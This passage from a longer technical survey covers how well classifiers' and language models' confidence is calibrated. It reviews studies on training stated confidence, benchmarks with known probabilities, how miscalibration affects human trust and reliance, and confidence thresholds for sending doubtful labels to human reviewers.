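The gains on individual texts were also smaller than the calibration errors suggest. For RoBERTa, the average penalty for predicting the votes fell from 2.00 to 1.28 bits with ordinary temperature scaling, then only to 1.24 when the temperature was fitted to votes and to 1.21 with the full correction. Part of that penalty comes from disagreement among the annotators, which no correction can remove. But using the votes as the target mostly fixed the average level of confidence, and a model that cannot distinguish divisive texts from clear ones still gives both similar probabilities.

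Softened labels are the least dependable option because they use the model's confidence as a stand-in for human disagreement. In one test with skin images and simulated annotators, they cut the error only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while temperature scaling on the votes cut it to 7.1%. The methods apply to any classifier that provides label probabilities, but the study included no prompted large language models, so the size of the gain for them is unknown.

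### Training a model to state its confidence

When a model provides no token probabilities, developers can train it to write down better ones. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earn a high reward. A response with stated confidence $c$ earned

$$2c - c^2 \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -c^2 \ \text{ if wrong}$$

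If an answer is right with probability $a$ and the stated confidence is $c$, the expected reward is $2ac - c^2$, which is highest when $c = a$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 100% gives an expected reward of 0.20, while 60% gives 0.36. The maximum expected reward is $a^2$, so it also increases when answers are more likely to be right.

After training, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Average confidence had been 52 percentage points above accuracy, and it fell to 4.5 points above. Accuracy barely changed. The training worked least well on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where the model still had moderate confidence in some wrong answers.

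A second version of the training taught the model to write a warning marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Average accuracy over six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Much of this gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%. There is clearer evidence that the marker is useful as a warning. Combined with a probe of the model's internal state, it flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers in one test, compared with 128 of 848 before training.

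These questions each had one right answer. In text classification, a model trained with the same reward would learn to state whatever probability its training labels define. If annotators split 60/40 on a text, the model would earn the most reward by stating 100% confidence when the reward uses the majority label, but 60% when it uses a random annotator's label. Developers who train on majority labels would therefore repeat the problem that Baan and colleagues described.

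### Testing against known probabilities

In ProbabilityBench, a benchmark of simulated memos from Dai and colleagues, a rule determines each outcome from a list of factors, such as a paper's novelty and the strength of its evidence. Each memo leaves out some of these factors. Adding up the probabilities over all the combinations of missing factors that fit the memo gives the exact chance of each outcome, for example an 86% chance that reviewers accept a particular paper.

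In October 2026, Dai and colleagues compared 16 models on peer review, leaked secrets and company defaults, with 25 labelled examples in each prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the other two settings. Half the models were decision models like Jev, and these produced ten of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy of probabilities. More expensive models did not reliably give better probabilities.

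Exact probabilities also show how far a perfectly calibrated model can be from the truth. About 24.1% of the simulated papers are accepted, so a model that answers "24.1%" for every paper is perfectly calibrated. The entropy of a 24.1% chance is 0.80 bits. With one factor hidden, the memo's contents reduce this to an average of 0.28 bits, so the constant answer has an epistemic error of 0.52 bits. With 50 labelled examples, GPT-5.6 Luna's average error was 0.59 bits, so it would have done better to ignore the memos and always give the overall acceptance rate.

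Calibration is also hard to measure precisely. When Dai and colleagues checked calibration within many groups of memos, even the true probabilities had a measured error above zero at every sample size they tried. Small differences between models' calibration errors may therefore be noise. The memos use fixed phrases, so the benchmark tests how well models weigh stated facts, and its results may not carry over to sarcasm or slang.

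### Calibration on new texts

The method of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assumes that the texts used for calibration and the texts classified later come from the same source. Suppose a project fits the temperature of 2.12 on product reviews, where labels with 95% confidence were right 80% of the time, and then applies the classifier to court records, where such labels are right only 60% of the time. The corrected confidence is still 80%, because the formula uses only the scores, which look the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

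Ambiguity can cause the same failure. A temperature fitted to votes from a forum of plain factual posts would be too low for a forum full of irony, where people disagree more about the labels, even if the model's knowledge of both forums were equally good.

Corrections for label preferences also transfer poorly. Bhatt and Ivanova reused each correction under a different condition and counted it as a success if it kept at least 80% of the original gains in both accuracy and balance between labels. Corrections succeeded in 22% of transfers to another dataset, but in only 10% of transfers to another model or another prompt. A project that rewords its prompt or switches models should therefore refit its corrections. Refitting may not take much data. In Tao and colleagues' test on small photographs, about 250 calibration images were enough for the methods that used votes.

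### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

Even perfect calibration does not distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge, as in the example of the two communities that used "blues". One randomly chosen vote per text is enough to set the temperature, but separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires at least two votes on some of the texts.

Temperature scaling can change the apparent split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one model splits its probability between two labels 95/5 and another splits it 5/95 for the same text. The standard formula attributes 0.29 bits of the 1-bit total to aleatoric uncertainty and 0.71 to epistemic. Dividing both models' scores by 2.12 turns their predictions into 80/20 and 20/80. The total is still 1 bit, but the aleatoric part is now 0.72 bits and the epistemic part 0.28. Neither the text nor the models' knowledge has changed,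 so a project that reports the two parts separately should also report whether it calibrated the models first.

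## What misplaced confidence does to trust

Trust is an attitude towards a classifier, and reliance is the act of following its labels. A moderator who has no time to read the posts can rely on a classifier while distrusting it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from human-factors research and adds that appropriate reliance also depends on how accurate the advice is. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) write that people over-rely when they treat AI advice as more accurate than it is, and under-rely when they dismiss correct advice.

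Relying on a label is warranted when the label is right. Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts and gets 80 right. Someone who follows every label is warranted in doing so for 80 posts and over-relies on the classifier for the other 20. Someone who follows only 50 labels, all of them right, never over-relies but ignores 30 correct labels.

The argument that misplaced confidence undermines trust has four premises:

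1. Users read a confidence of 90% as a 90% chance that the label is right.
2. On some texts, the confidence is too high.
3. Users discover the resulting errors.
4. They then discount the classifier's labels, even on texts it labels well.

The second premise is well supported. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, for example, labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave with at least 90% confidence were right only 64% of the time on a typical task. The other three premises are about people, and the evidence for them comes from tasks other than text classification.

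### Do people take confidence at face value?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants made a first guess, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but the confidence it displayed averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

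Participants adopted 40% of the advice in the first group, 57% in the second and 70% in the third, although the advice was equally accurate in all three. They got no feedback, and most of those with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right. Only 26% of the third group recognised that their AI was overconfident. People seem to take a percentage at face value when they have nothing to check it against.

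People also respond to how an answer is worded. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was right. Answers that began "I am sure" got higher estimates than those that began "I am somewhat sure", and "I am not sure" got the lowest. Longer explanations also raised the estimates but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A project that shows a written reason beside each label could therefore make the label more convincing just by lengthening the reason.

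In the ICML paper *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems*, Kejriwal (2026) argues that people misread such words because they interpret them as if a person had used them. Kejriwal sorts uncertainty into four kinds.

| | Internal | Communicated |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | A degree of belief | Hedges such as "I think" |
| **Model** | Risk, which training minimises over the data | Wording that training has fitted to people's preferences |

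A reader may take a model's "I think" as a degree of belief, but the model may hedge because people rewarded hedging during training. This is a good reason not to assume that the words are accurate, but calibration is measured by results. If 80% of the labels a model marks "fairly certain" on a project's own texts are right, the phrase is informative there, whatever process produced it.

### Do users discover the errors?

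The argument that misplaced confidence damages trust is weakest where it assumes that people discover the errors. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for confidence computed from the models' token probabilities. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, though this may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

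Posts are often easier to judge than exam questions, since anyone who reads "Great, another meeting" can form a view. But a project uses a classifier so that people don't have to read every post. The project's staff will probably learn of errors only if someone audits the labels or a user appeals a decision.

Ambiguous texts make a classifier's errors harder to identify, because readers can see an error even where the label matches the majority view. If a classifier labels a remark "negative" with 98% confidence and 49% of readers would have chosen "positive", nearly half of the readers will count the label as a confident mistake. If the classifier had reported 51% confidence, they would have known that the label was uncertain.

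### How trust falls and how slowly it returns

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to test what happens after people discover that an AI's confidence was misplaced. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the AI was correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

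In the control group, the AI's confidence was informative throughout. The AI was right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when right and 20% to 55% when wrong. Another group saw ten such questions, then five that the AI got wrong with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and its judgements were right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Five right answers given with low confidence did less damage. On the questions after those five, participants earned an average of 4.0 cents per question if they had seen the confident errors and 4.2 if they had seen the underconfident answers, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

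A second experiment varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

The fall in bets after a single error was small enough to be due to chance. After five errors, participants eventually relearned how to use the confidence scores and judged the answers almost as well as the control group did, but they still trusted the scores less and bet less.

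Some of this caution was reasonable. By question 15, a typical participant in the five-error group had seen seven or eight answers with a confidence of 70% or more, and five of them were wrong. By the end, though, the participant had seen about 19 such answers, and about 14 were right, so the low bets were harder to justify.

Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors came only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and 0.53 cents on the other. A classifier that is confidently wrong about slang could therefore also lose some of its users' trust on posts without slang, though probably less than on posts with slang.

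*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that feedback on an accurate system's results generally increased people's trust in it. Trust dropped after people followed the system and did worse because of it, and their next predictions were also worse. That analysis was exploratory, but its findings agree with those of the betting game on the fourth premise.

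### The opposite worry: too much trust

Many users never get feedback, so critics of the argument can reply that the usual harm is misplaced trust, not lost trust. Li and colleagues tested this most directly. They repeated the photograph task with another 126 people. During ten practice photographs, the researchers told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and told them after each photograph whether their answer was right. Neither experiment gave feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

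| AI | Feedback in practice | Recognised overconfidence | Trust in its predictions | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | No | – | 5.2 | 57% | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident | No | 26% | 5.2 | 70% | 7.2 points |
| Well calibrated | Yes | – | 5.0 | 59% | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | Yes | 74% | 4.4 | 46% | 8.0 points |

The trust ratings come from a questionnaire, and the last column shows how much the AI's advice improved people's answers. Without feedback, people trusted the overconfident AI as much as the calibrated one and followed more of its wrong advice. With feedback, most recognised the overconfidence, but they also trusted the predictions less and rejected more of the right ones, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. The overconfident AI improved their answers by about the same amount with or without feedback, and by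 less than a calibrated AI did.

Both sides are therefore right about different users. A labelling project that never checks its labels should expect over-reliance, while one that finds confident errors should expect some under-reliance afterwards. Li and colleagues ran the two experiments one after the other, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive feedback. They also told participants about the overconfidence, which real users would have to work out for themselves.

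A general warning can lower trust in a model without showing people which answers to doubt, so it is a poor substitute for accurate confidence. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw risk messages about using language models for health information trusted the models less than people who saw no message, but were about as confident in their decisions on when to use them (3.85 versus 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 5).

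Even accurate confidence may not improve decisions, because people who know that a label is doubtful may not be able to supply a better one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which displayed confidence brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate, because they could not tell right outputs from wrong ones with the same confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which an answer's wording matched the model's actual confidence, people were better at recognising doubtful answers, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam experiments, people who overruled a model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

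### Do people respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty?

Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) tested whether it matters to people why an AI is unsure. In their study, *More Than Confidence Scores*, presented at the information-systems conference AMCIS, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with AI help. Participants relied on the AI less when told about either kind of uncertainty than when shown only a prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced their reliance more than epistemic uncertainty did. Those told about uncertainty were also modestly more satisfied with the system.

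The same team's 2025 report, *Layers of Uncertainty*, describes the same task and number of participants, and also reports the stronger effect for aleatoric uncertainty. But it adds that low uncertainty raised trust above the level for predictions alone, so the amount of uncertainty evidently matters as well as its source.

Holstein and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds. In each of two experiments, 80 people estimated house prices, saw an AI's price range, and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

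$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

The middle of the AI's range counts as the advice. Someone who first estimates \$300,000, sees a range centred on \$400,000 and moves to \$350,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, one group learned that the uncertainty came from the data, and the other learned that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Wider ranges reduced reliance in both groups, and the stated source made almost no difference. In the second experiment, some participants saw a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Their average weight of advice was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high, and the two kinds had similar effects. Showing the ratings separately did not change overall reliance, but people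 rejected advice more often when a rating was high.

Holstein and colleagues tested only 80 people per experiment, so they could have missed a modest difference. They also excluded anyone who failed a test on the meaning of the terms, so ordinary users may find the distinction harder to understand than the participants did. For now, the evidence that people respond more strongly to one kind of uncertainty than the other is weak.

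It is also unclear that people should rely on a label differently depending on whether its uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Two labels that each have a 30% chance of being wrong deserve the same reliance, whatever the reason. The reason matters for deciding what to do next, such as asking someone who knows the slang or fetching the rest of the thread. Neither team measured that decision.

### Sending doubtful texts to reviewers

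Organisations that cannot check every label often set a confidence threshold. They accept the classifier's label when its confidence meets the threshold and have a person review the text when it does not. The review is meant to catch wrong labels before anyone acts on them, which is a different aim from choosing the texts that would be most informative for experts to label.

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 posts and gets 1,000 wrong. The errors include 600 of the 2,000 labels with confidence below 80%, 300 of the 3,000 between 80% and 95%, and 100 of the 5,000 above 95%. If reviewers always find the right label, the options are:

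| Texts reviewed | Labelled automatically | Errors left | Error rate of automatic labels | Errors caught per 100 extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| Below 80% confidence | 80% | 400 | 5% | 30 |
| Below 95% confidence | 50% | 100 | 2% | 10 |
| All | 0% | 0 | – | 2 |

Each increase in the threshold requires more reviews per error caught. The model made the last 100 errors with high confidence, so reviewers won't see them at any threshold below 95%. These errors may also be concentrated in one group of posts, such as those that use a community's slang, which the overall error rate would not show.

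When people review only the labels below a confidence threshold, overconfidence lets more errors through unreviewed. A classifier with Luna's typical figures would give at least 90% confidence to 8,600 of 10,000 labels, and about 3,100 of those would be wrong. With Claude Sonnet 5's figures, only about 60 wrong labels would pass a 90% threshold, but people would have to review 9,000 texts.

The best threshold depends on costs. If a reviewer always finds the right label, a review is worthwhile when

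$$(1-s)\,c_{\text{error}} > c_{\text{review}}$$

where $s$ is the chance that the label is right and the two costs are those of a wrong label and a review. If an error costs as much as five reviews, people should review any label with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A label with 90% confidence appears to have only a 10% chance, so it passes. If such labels are really wrong 36% of the time, every one of them should have gone to a reviewer.

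Calibration alone does not remove the trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting a well-calibrated model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its right answers, because its confidence scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

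A confidence threshold can leave many errors among the labels it accepts. Farr and colleagues combined the confidence of three models to rank one model's labels for political stance, 76% of which were right. The least confident fifth contained about half of the errors. Out of 1,000 labels, reviewers who checked the 200 least confident would find about 120 errors, but about 120 more would remain among the other 800, an error rate of 15%.

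Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they should choose a label before seeing the model's, because seeing it sways people. A single reviewer provides only one opinion on an ambiguous text, so a project that requires a fair decision may need several reviewers.

### A test in content moderation

A project can also train a separate model to predict which labels are wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*, using nine language models, 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Their predictor was a simple regression that combined token probabilities, entropy, stated confidence and two flags the language model could use to abstain. It learned from labels already marked right or wrong, about 3,500 for the texts. Any label whose predicted chance of being right fell below a threshold went to a reviewer.

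The GPT-4o mini results on the texts show how much the predictor helped. The test set had about 900 labels, 150 of them wrong. The numbers of errors caught and missed can be calculated from the accuracy scores that Bachar and colleagues report.

| Rule | Sent to review | Errors caught | Errors missed | Reported cost | Simple cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 0 | 0 | 150 | \$127 | 150 |
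| Small gap between the top two probabilities | 331 | 117 | 33 | \$132 | 245 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 105 | 45 | \$38 | 140 |

The predictor caught nearly as many errors as the simpler rule and needed fewer than half as many reviews. Even so, 30% of the errors passed as trustworthy.

The saving in money is less certain. Bachar and colleagues calculate the cost as

$$C = c_{\text{error}}\,M + (c_{\text{review}} - c_{\text{error}})\,E + c_{\text{review}}\,F$$

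where $M$ is the number of missed errors, $E$ the number of caught errors and $F$ the number of right labels sent to review. A caught error already saves money because it no longer counts in $M$, and the formula then subtracts its cost again. The table's last column counts each missed error as 1 and each review as 0.64, the cost ratio the researchers used. On that count, the predictor saves only 7% compared with trusting every label, and the simpler rule costs more than no review at all. Reviews are so expensive at this ratio that they pay only if at least 64% of the reviewed labels are wrong. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the three rules would cost 150, 66 and 60, so both kinds of review would be well worth it and the predictor's advantage would be small.

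On the videos, the results varied by model, and a lower cost could come with more missed errors. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predictor cut the reported cost from \$51 to \$40 and the number of reviews from 90 to 20. But judging by the accuracy scores, it caught only about 8 of the 45 errors, while the simpler rule caught about 30. A platform that mainly wants to keep harmful videos away from children might reasonably prefer the simpler rule, even though it costs more.

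The two flags record the reason for a model's uncertainty. A model could flag a case because the evidence was inconclusive, for instance when a transcript was missing, or because the moderation policy did not cover it. Bachar and colleagues propose sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the policy. They call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, but both are aleatoric when the text and codebook are fixed. Neither flag covers cases where a model has not learned a slang word and labels the post confidently anyway. The flags are still useful for routing. Models used them for less than 5% of the items, but removing them clearly raised costs for two of the Gemini models.

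*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) compares the reasons that several AI agents give for their labels. Two agents can reach the same label for different reasons, which a vote count would record as agreement. On the study's test set, this comparison was better than measures of disagreement among the agents at identifying texts that divided human annotators. The study did not measure whether the comparison improved reviewers' decisions or reduced their workload.
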